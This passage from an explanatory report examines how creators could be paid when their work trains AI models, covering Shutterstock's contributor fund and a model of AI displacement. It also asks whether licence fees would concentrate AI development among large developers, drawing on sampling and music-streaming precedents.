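| Downloads | $7,000 | $2,000 | $1,000 |
| Estimated contribution | $3,000 | $3,000 | $4,000 |

The last row needs explanation. If the library valued each photographer by what the model would lose without them, both sunset photographers would get nothing, because each can replace the other, and no one would receive $6,000 of the fee. A better method, the Shapley value, adds the photographers one at a time, in every possible order, and averages what each contributes. Whichever sunset photographer comes first contributes the full 60 percent, and the other contributes nothing. Each comes first in half the orders, so each gets 30 percent.

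Dai and colleagues base the payments in their proposed collective on a related method, so that original creators earn in proportion to what they add. In practice, the collective would have to rely on estimates that a photographer couldn't check, and small changes in the method could cause large changes in payments.

The simpler rules also have problems. Paying per picture encourages people to upload many nearly identical pictures. Paying by downloads rewards the pictures customers like to look at, which may not be the ones that contributed most to the model's training. Equal shares cost little to administer but give people a reason to open extra accounts. Every formula also requires the seller to know whose work it sold. An audit of more than 1,800 public datasets, cited by Jia and colleagues, found that over 70 percent omitted licence information.

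### Shutterstock's Contributor Fund

Shutterstock records every picture in every dataset, so it can avoid that last problem. It divides the contributors' money according to how much of each contributor's content a buyer received, which is the second rule in the table. Income from pictures that customers generate with the AI tools on its site goes into the same fund. Contributors see a lump sum, without a list of the pictures or buyers that produced it.

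The payments seem to be tiny. In 2023 a photographer named Kneschke gathered figures with a median of $0.0069 a picture, or $6.90 per thousand. He multiplied the median by the 615 million pictures in Shutterstock's library and estimated that the company had paid out about $4.24 million, according to PetaPixel's *Shutterstock May Have Paid Out Over $4 Million* (2023). The total is a rough guess because it applies the median to every picture, although buyers order selected sets and a few contributors may have earned much more.

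For comparison, Shutterstock pays contributors half of the net revenue from one of its subscriptions, divided by use. In an example from Shutterstock's *Unlimited downloads subscriber share*, a contributor whose items make up 3 of the 20 points used by one subscriber gets 3/20 of $19.50, or $2.92. At Kneschke's median, a contributor would need more than 420 pictures in the training fund to earn as much. For ordinary downloads, Shutterstock pays between 15 and 40 percent, depending on how many a contributor has sold, so the 20 percent rate for training is near the bottom of that range.

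Since June 2023 the company has also accepted pictures for training that it would not offer to ordinary customers, so photographers can earn money from work it would otherwise reject.

### A model in which payment ends sales

In *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement*, Luo, Manzoor and colleagues (2026) model what happens if that becomes the usual arrangement. Their platform sells creators' pictures alongside pictures from an AI model trained on them, with a payment scheme inspired by Shutterstock's fund. In one version, creators must allow training to sell on the platform and are paid nothing for it. In the other, they may refuse, and those who agree split a fixed share of the income from AI pictures.

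The following example uses the values from Luo and colleagues' charts, converted to dollars and 1,000 customers. Two photographers have different styles. To a customer whose taste matches the style exactly, one photographer's picture is worth $70 and the other's is worth $40. Customers' tastes are spread evenly between the two styles, and a picture loses up to $100 of its value as a customer's taste moves from its style to the other. An AI picture suits every customer's taste perfectly and is worth $55, the average of $70 and $40.

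The platform sets one price for both photographers' pictures and another for AI pictures. It pays each photographer 30 percent of their sales. Staying on the platform costs the $70 photographer about $900 and the $40 photographer about $520. The income figures in the table are rounded, with those costs already subtracted.

| | Before AI | Training unpaid | Training paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a photographer's picture | $27.50 | $35.10 | $62.50 |
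| Price of an AI picture | none sold | $55 | $55 |
| Sales by the $70 photographer | 425 | 349 | 75 |
| Sales by the $40 photographer | 125 | 49 | 0 |
| AI pictures sold | 0 | 602 | 925 |
| Income of the $70 photographer | $2,600 | $2,800 | $8,100 |
| Income of the $40 photographer | $500 | $0 | $7,100 |
| Platform's profit | $10,600 | $42,900 | $38,900 |
| Customers' gain beyond the price paid | $9,800 | $6,200 | $300 |
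| Total gain | $23,500 | $51,900 | $54,400 |

When photographers aren't paid for training, the platform can't charge more than $35.10 for a photographer's picture, because it needs the photographer to sell enough to stay and keep supplying data. At that price the $40 photographer sells 49 pictures and receives 30 percent of the income, which just covers the cost of staying. At any higher price the photographer would leave and withdraw the pictures from training. Every AI picture would then be worth $20 less, and customers would have to work harder to get what they wanted.

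Payment removes that constraint. The platform sells 925 AI pictures for about $50,900 and gives the photographers 30 percent, or roughly $7,600 each. The $40 photographer will now stay without selling a single picture. The platform keeps 70 percent of every sale whether the customer buys from a photographer or the AI, so it gains from selling a photographer's picture only if it can charge more than $55. At a price of P dollars, 10 × (70 − P) customers will buy from the $70 photographer, and each brings in P − 55 dollars more than an AI sale would. The platform therefore chooses the P that makes this as large as possible:

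10 × (70 − P) × (P − 55)

The best price is halfway between $55 and $70, or $62.50. Only 75 devoted customers still pay it.

Both photographers are much better off than when training was unpaid, and the total gain rises by about 5 percent because many customers switch to a picture that suits them better. But those customers pay the full value of that picture, and customers overall lose nearly all their gains from cheap photographs, even though the quality and price of the AI pictures have not changed. The platform loses about $4,000, so in this example it would pay for training only if the law required it. If staying on the platform cost the photographers more, the platform might choose to pay for training, because keeping them through sales would become more expensive.

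Better AI widens the gap between the paid and unpaid arrangements. If AI pictures were worth $70, under the paid arrangement the platform would sell only AI pictures, and each photographer would earn $10,500 before costs, all of it from training. Under the unpaid arrangement, the platform would charge more for AI pictures, but the photographers' price and sales would stay the same.

Luo and colleagues also tried dividing the AI money by each photographer's contribution to quality instead of equally. In the example, this moves about $2,100 from the $40 photographer to the other without changing any price or sale. The formula matters more if the weaker photographer's pictures barely improve the model, because payment by contribution may then be too low for that photographer to stay, while an equal share is still enough.

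### Would a real platform behave this way?

Luo and colleagues derived these results mathematically and didn't test them on sales or prices. Shutterstock's 2025 financial results look a little like the model's prediction. The division that includes data licensing grew by double digits, while the company reported continuing trouble in its content business. But companies with competing AI image generators could have caused both by buying data and taking customers, without any change in what Shutterstock charged for photographs.

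The model's result also depends on AI pictures being easy to make. In the example, the $40 photographer starts selling again if a good AI picture takes a customer more than about $36 worth of effort. That is a lot of effort, about two thirds of what the picture is worth, and AI tools are becoming easier to use.

A more doubtful assumption is that a creator who leaves takes the training data too. Shutterstock's opt-out applies only to future datasets, so a photographer can't remove pictures that a developer has already bought. Leaving would still deprive the platform of new work, and some photographers on Unsplash have withheld theirs. Luo and colleagues accept that if a platform can keep old pictures permanently, it has less reason to protect the sales of creators it doesn't pay.

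A platform has even less reason to preserve one photographer's sales when it has thousands of photographers instead of two. Losing one sunset photographer would hardly affect Shutterstock. The unpaid version of the model, in which the platform preserves the weaker photographer's sales, therefore seems to overstate how well most real contributors would do. They could lose their customers to AI whether or not anyone pays them for training, in which case payment would leave them better off. The model's warning is more relevant to a large group of creators who could threaten to leave together, and who might give up that threat in return for a share of the AI income.

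The platform must also control the price of the creators' own work. That is realistic for stock photographs. In *Contributor responses to the interim report* (2026), from Britain's inquiry into Shutterstock's planned merger with Getty Images, one contributor said that Shutterstock had cut royalties in 2020 and that photographers had no alternative with similar reach. Such control is much less realistic for books. A developer that licenses HarperCollins titles has no say in their retail prices, so it can't raise those prices to steer readers to a chatbot.

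## Whether licensing concentrates AI development in fewer firms

In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told the U.S. Copyright Office that a multi-billion-dollar company might be able to license its training data, but that "smaller, more agile startups" would be shut out. Anthropic made much the same argument. Stratton quotes both as admissions that large developers can afford to pay, and finds their concern for start-ups unconvincing. The two companies could be right even though both had money at stake. Whether licensing would shut out small developers depends on how copyright owners charge and whether they will sell to those developers at all.

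### A flat fee or a percentage

Suppose a licence for a large library costs $500 million a year. A developer with annual revenue of $10 billion would pay 5 percent of its revenue, while a start-up with revenue of $50 million would owe ten times its annual revenue. If the owners charged 3 percent of revenue instead, the large developer would pay $300 million and the start-up $1.5 million.

The flat fee and the 3 percent charge on revenue cost the same for a developer with revenue of about $16.7 billion. Above that, the flat fee is cheaper, so the very largest developers have a reason to prefer it. The South Korean news site iNews24 (Jung, 2026) put OpenAI's annualised revenue at about $50 billion in September 2026. At 3 percent, OpenAI would pay about $1.5 billion a year.

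Charging a percentage of revenue doesn't remove every fixed cost. In *Content Licensing Agreements Will Concentrate Markets Without Standardized Access*, Peukert (2025) points out that developers also need specialists to negotiate and audit large agreements. If that work costs $2 million a year regardless of the developer's size, the start-up spends a total of 7 percent of its revenue on licensing, while the large developer spends 3.02 percent.

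Owners can also turn a percentage back into something like a flat fee by asking for an advance or a minimum payment. Advances had this effect in sampling. In the 2003 example, the same sample cost 90 cents a copy on a single that sold 10,000 copies and 9 cents a copy on one that sold 500,000.

Revenue-based rates also depend on which revenue counts. A start-up that sells only a chatbot earns all its money from its model. A company that builds a model into its search engine or office software could say that the model brings in very little. Without a rule for dividing such income, the larger company might pay the lower rate.

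### Licence fees and computing budgets

Even a high flat fee may be small compared with what the largest developers spend on computing. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*. News Corp's contract with OpenAI averages about $50 million a year, or 0.1 percent of that amount.

In the European Parliament study, Peukert counted at least $300 million in deals with news publishers, scientific publishers and book authors by September 2025. According to *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026), Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, which is about $300 million every three days.

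Secret deals would raise the total, and developers have so far licensed only a small part of what they use. But licensing all the books in the *Bartz* settlement at HarperCollins's price would cost about $2.4 billion, less than 5 percent of OpenAI's computing budget for 2026. A company that can't raise billions for chips already can't compete at this level, with or without licences. The law professor Daryl Lim, quoted in PYMNTS's *Generative AI Forces Copyright and Antitrust to Collide*, says the few firms that can train on such large collections often also control computing, data, cloud services and distribution.

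Licences matter more to smaller developers. Epoch AI breaks down the 2025 spending of Anthropic and two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to publish their accounts when they went public. The table shows how a licence at News Corp's price would have affected each developer. MiniMax's accounts cover nine months and Z.ai's cover six, so the table scales both up to a full year. Anthropic's figures come from press reports of its projections.

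| | Anthropic | MiniMax | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.5 billion | $71 million | $54 million |
| Total spending | $9.7 billion | $419 million | $624 million |
| A $50 million licence as a share of revenue | 1% | 71% | 93% |
| A $50 million licence as a share of spending | 0.5% | 12% | 8% |
| Cost of a licence at 3% of revenue | $135 million | $2.1 million | $1.6 million |

A $50 million licence wouldn't necessarily have put either Chinese company out of business, since investors were already covering very large losses. But it would have used up most of a year's revenue and covered only one publisher's work. The breakdown doesn't show what either company paid for data. Any such payments would be part of the spending on everything except computing and staff, which came to $86 million at MiniMax and $48 million at Z.ai over the periods in their accounts.

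Some start-ups need much less data because they adapt an existing model instead of training their own. Peukert cites a study of 310 models fine-tuned on small, carefully chosen datasets. Most beat the models they started from, and also beat OpenAI's GPT-4 on a wide range of tasks. Such a start-up might need to license only one specialised collection. It would still depend on whoever made the original model, so fine-tuning helps competition between AI products more than between the companies that build large models.

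### Paying so that rivals must pay too

Large developers have bought licences from owners who hadn't sued them, while telling judges in other cases that they didn't need licences. Lemley and Noti-Victor, two American law professors, suggest that paying may appeal to these developers partly because it hurts smaller rivals more than it hurts them. They call this anticompetitive acquiescence. OpenAI and a few others trained their first models without paying. Each licence they sign now is evidence of a market for training data, which may weaken the fair use defence for everyone. A newcomer may then have to pay from the start, without income from a model it trained for free.

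Suppose a broad fair use ruling would save an established developer $100 million a year in fees but would also let in competitors who reduce its profits by $300 million. The developer is better off continuing to pay the fees if they prevent more than a third of that loss.

Lemley and Noti-Victor see a precedent in music streaming. For almost a decade, the established services didn't object to paying songwriters a second royalty that arguably duplicated one they already paid. Congress made the payments mandatory in 2018 without controversy.

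Lemley and Noti-Victor don't claim to know what the developers intended, and they accept that a company may pay simply to end uncertainty. Some deals probably have a more ordinary explanation, such as Google's wish for reliable access to Reddit's posts. Developers are also spending heavily on lawyers to establish that training is free, an odd thing to do if they want it to be expensive. But a newcomer faces the same cost whatever the motive. (Lemley represents Anthropic and Stability AI, which would benefit if judges gave licensing deals less weight, as he and Noti-Victor recommend.)

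Jing (2026), who investigated the AI industry for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), replies in *Fears of Anticompetitive Acquiescence in AI Copyright Do Not Survive Empiricism* that a stricter rule burdens a small developer only if someone enforces it. Jing argues that copyright owners rarely will, because suing a start-up with four engineers costs about as much as suing a large company, and the owner can recover much less. Suppose a lawsuit costs $10 million and has a 30 percent chance of success. It would be worth suing a large developer that could pay $500 million, since the expected recovery is $150 million, but not a start-up with $5 million, where the expected recovery is $1.5 million.

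The lawsuits so far mostly fit this account, as nearly all the defendants are well funded. Jing cites research that found a similar pattern in patent lawsuits, where firms that own patents but make no products prefer to sue companies with plenty of cash, even when the cash has nothing to do with the alleged infringement.

Jing's conclusion that informed investors should worry less about start-ups being sued seems too optimistic. Venture investors make most of their money from the few start-ups that become large, and copyright owners will want to sue those. Samplers had the same problem, because a hit attracted claims that an obscure record might have escaped.

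### Ross, and start-ups that bought licences

An owner may also sue a small company to stop it competing, even if the company could never pay damages. If a start-up threatens to take $20 million a year in sales from the owner, spending $10 million on a lawsuit may be a good investment.

Thomson Reuters had reason to fear competition from Ross, which had tried and failed to buy a licence before the lawsuit. The cost of defending itself led Ross to close in 2021. The trial judge didn't rule on fair use until 2025, so even a victory would have come too late. Ross's closure is good evidence that litigation can remove a small developer. But we can learn little from it about the effect of licence prices, because Ross couldn't get a licence for the headnotes from Thomson Reuters.

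The start-ups known to have bought licences don't show much about entry either:

- Suno is still in business, but it had already grown large on unlicensed recordings when Warner agreed to a licence.
- Udio also kept operating after its deal with Universal, but without downloads.
- Songfox is a better test because it was the first customer for STIM's new licence in Sweden, but one small company can't establish that others could grow the same way.

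A small company could afford to license less famous music. Some independent labels have accepted €0.30 to €2 a track, and at those prices 100,000 tracks would cost between €30,000 and €200,000. Stratton also lists new marketplaces, including Created by Humans and Human Native AI, that aim to arrange licences especially for smaller developers. Standard terms would save those developers much of the cost of negotiating.

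Stratton also relies on an expert witness for the music publishers, who noted that new technology companies, including Pandora, YouTube and Spotify, had often said they couldn't afford licences and then succeeded after licensing. These companies all survived, so the list leaves out any that failed or never started because of the cost. Streaming also became concentrated in a few large firms. By 2021 Spotify, Apple and Amazon together had more than half of the world market, even though American services pay songwriters mainly a percentage of revenue. Other things clearly helped those companies grow, but the example shows that a proportional fee doesn't guarantee a market with many competitors.

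### Exclusive deals and data that platforms own

García, another law professor, warns that exclusive licences are creating "data moats" around the largest developers. A start-up can't bid for a nine-figure contract or offer an owner early access to advanced AI tools. Peukert adds that a deal can be exclusive in effect, for example if only one buyer gets volume discounts or new material early.

García's main examples don't support the claim that these deals are exclusive. Reddit has licensed its posts to both Google and OpenAI, and News Corp has signed with both OpenAI and Meta. *The Economics of AI Training Data* reports that most training licences let the owner sell to others. It treats News Corp's deal with OpenAI as an exception that earned a premium for exclusivity, which seems inconsistent with the later sale to Meta. It also notes that OpenAI pays News Corp partly in credits for using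 its models. An owner that builds its own products around those models may find it hard to switch, so the relationship can become closer without an exclusive contract.

Owners usually sell to several buyers, partly because exclusivity is expensive. If five developers would each pay $20 million for an archive, one of them would have to offer more than $100 million to get it alone. That makes sense only if shutting out the other four adds more than $80 million to its profits, which it won't if they can train on similar archives. Exclusivity is therefore a greater danger for material with no good substitute, such as an unusual set of medical records.

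Some companies don't need to buy an archive because they already own a platform. Meta runs Facebook and Instagram, and xAI acquired Twitter. Sag points out that only a limited number of large platforms holding users' work don't already belong to a major technology company. A platform's owner can write permission to train into the terms that users accept, while a rival without a platform has to negotiate. Requiring licences would increase this advantage, since the platform's owner would pay nothing for material that its rivals had to buy. The advantage can also grow over time. Cooper, Martens and colleagues (2025), in *The Law and Economics of Generative AI and Copyright*, note that developers are building AI into services people already use, which gives those services' owners a private supply of new data.

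In the Kernochan Center's *Kernochan Symposium 2024* (2024), a speaker who had worked on an FTC round table about AI and the creative economy said the agency had told the U.S. Copyright Office that competition law and consumer protection law both had a role to play. That comment concerns which laws apply and is not a finding that any licence had harmed competition.

Jing thinks antitrust law can already deal with exclusive licences that lock out rivals. García thinks it is too slow, and cites the FTC's case against Meta over acquisitions the agency had cleared about a decade earlier. García's argument is stronger for a market that changes this fast, because a start-up that can't get data this year gains nothing from a judgment ten years later.

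### Open, academic and foreign developers

A developer that releases an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, may earn nothing from it directly. In that case, the developer could afford a fee of three percent of its revenue from the model, but owners would receive nothing and so have little reason to accept those terms. They could try to charge the companies that earn money by running the model, if they can identify them.

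The other terms are harder to reconcile with open release. Once other people have downloaded a model and can remove its safeguards, the developer can't enforce a limit on quotation, like the 200 words in the HarperCollins deal. It also can't recall their copies when a three-year licence expires. Owners who want such limits will probably sell only to developers that keep their models private. Microsoft's template contract is an exception because it requires the developer to release the model, which suits owners who want the model itself.

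Legal uncertainty also discourages openness about data. The creators of the Pile received takedown demands after publishing what they had collected, and a company that keeps its corpus secret is harder to sue. Cooper and colleagues argue that the uncertainty favours companies with large legal teams and makes existing datasets harder for public-interest projects to reuse.

Universities could get an exemption. Peukert proposes free training for non-commercial research, with a payment to creators if someone later turns the result into a product. Without that payment, a company could avoid the fee by having a university train its model.

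Foreign developers may not have to pay licence fees, but a flat fee would burden them more if they did. China's six leading AI firms together earn about 10 percent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. The average Chinese firm in that group therefore earns about one thirtieth as much as the average of the two American firms, so the same flat fee would take about thirty times as large a share of its AI revenue.

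A developer can train in a country that doesn't require a licence. If only some countries demand payment, licensing may move development abroad without reducing the number of developers worldwide. Peukert reports that research output, patents and the founding of new companies grow about 0.5 percent faster in countries that permit text and data mining or have similar exceptions. This is a correlation, and these countries may differ in other ways that help new companies.

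### The gap between major and independent labels

The worry that licensing will hurt small AI developers has a precedent in sampling, where a major label can recover the fixed costs of clearance from its hits more easily than an independent label can. Those costs have probably grown, because a label now has more owners to find and satisfy. Peukert cites research showing that the number of songwriters and publishers per track has tripled over 60 years.

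The evidence for a gap between major and independent labels is mostly individual cases, such as Danny Brown spending $70,000 of a $100,000 advance on samples. DMG puts the share of smaller artists who can't afford to go ahead at about 90 percent. That is closer to a measurement, but it covers one firm's enquiries and separates artists by budget rather than by label.

The two studies of sampling after 1991 don't settle whether licence fees mainly hurt small artists. McLeish looked only at songs that reached the charts, so she couldn't show what happened to small records that didn't. Watson found that sampling fell most among prominent artists, the opposite of what one would expect if small artists were hurt most. The likely reason is that copyright owners watched successful records more closely, so an unknown rapper could use an unlicensed sample and hope that nobody noticed. That explanation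 fits Jing's account of AI lawsuits.

To measure the gap properly, researchers would need records of clearance requests from both kinds of label, including requests that musicians gave up on. They would need similar records from AI developers to count the start-ups that abandoned a product because they couldn't license the data.

### Licence terms that help or hurt small developers

| Terms | Effect on a small developer |
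|---|---|
| Flat fee for a whole library | Raises the barrier most, unless the fee is tiny |
| Percentage of revenue with a large advance | Almost as hard to afford at the start |
| Percentage of revenue with no minimum | Cheap at first, but the cost of negotiating remains |
| Small fee for each work, open to every buyer | Affordable for a narrow product, expensive for a huge corpus |
| Exclusive licence to someone else | Shuts the developer out if the material has no substitute |
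| Compulsory licence at a percentage of revenue | Lowers the barrier and prevents refusals |

A free exception would cost a small developer even less than any of these licences. But if the exception is as uncertain as American fair use, the developer may still have to defend its training in court. García notes that Google fought over Google Books for about a decade, which would have put a start-up out of business. A small developer might prefer a known fee of 3 percent to a free right it can't afford to defend.

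García proposes a compulsory licence that applies only after an owner has dealt exclusively with one developer for a limited time, perhaps six months. The official terms would be slightly worse than the two sides could normally negotiate, so owners would have a reason to avoid exclusive deals. Six months is a short wait for an archive of old novels but far too long for daily news. The plan also wouldn't have helped Ross, because an owner that licenses nobody and trains its own products hasn't made an exclusive deal and so would never trigger the compulsory licence.

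Peukert's statutory licence would have covered Ross, because it would be open to every qualified developer. Larger firms would pay more in total. Of the options here, it does the most to keep small developers in the market, if officials set a reasonable rate and don't add a large minimum fee. It would also take away an owner's right to refuse, which many creators care about for reasons other than money.

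*Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) argues that the people who produce information should bargain together, because otherwise AI will concentrate wealth in too few hands. Collective bargaining could move money from developers to creators, but it wouldn't necessarily increase the number of developers. A high flat fee might leave the largest companies with less money but also fewer rivals. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) adds that forcing all owners into one pool could create a monopoly over data. A pool with that much power would need a court or tribunal to limit its prices, as ASCAP does.

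A collecting society could also make it cheaper to bring claims against small developers. Jing warns that it could file large numbers of standardised claims, much as some patent owners send thousands of similar letters to small businesses and settle for a few thousand dollars each. Bridgeport's 901-page complaint showed how a single owner could do something similar with samples.

An exemption would reduce that risk at little cost to owners. If a society charged 3 percent only on revenue above $10 million, a developer below that level would owe nothing. The $50 million start-up would pay $1.2 million instead of $1.5 million, and the $10 billion developer would still pay $299.7 million.
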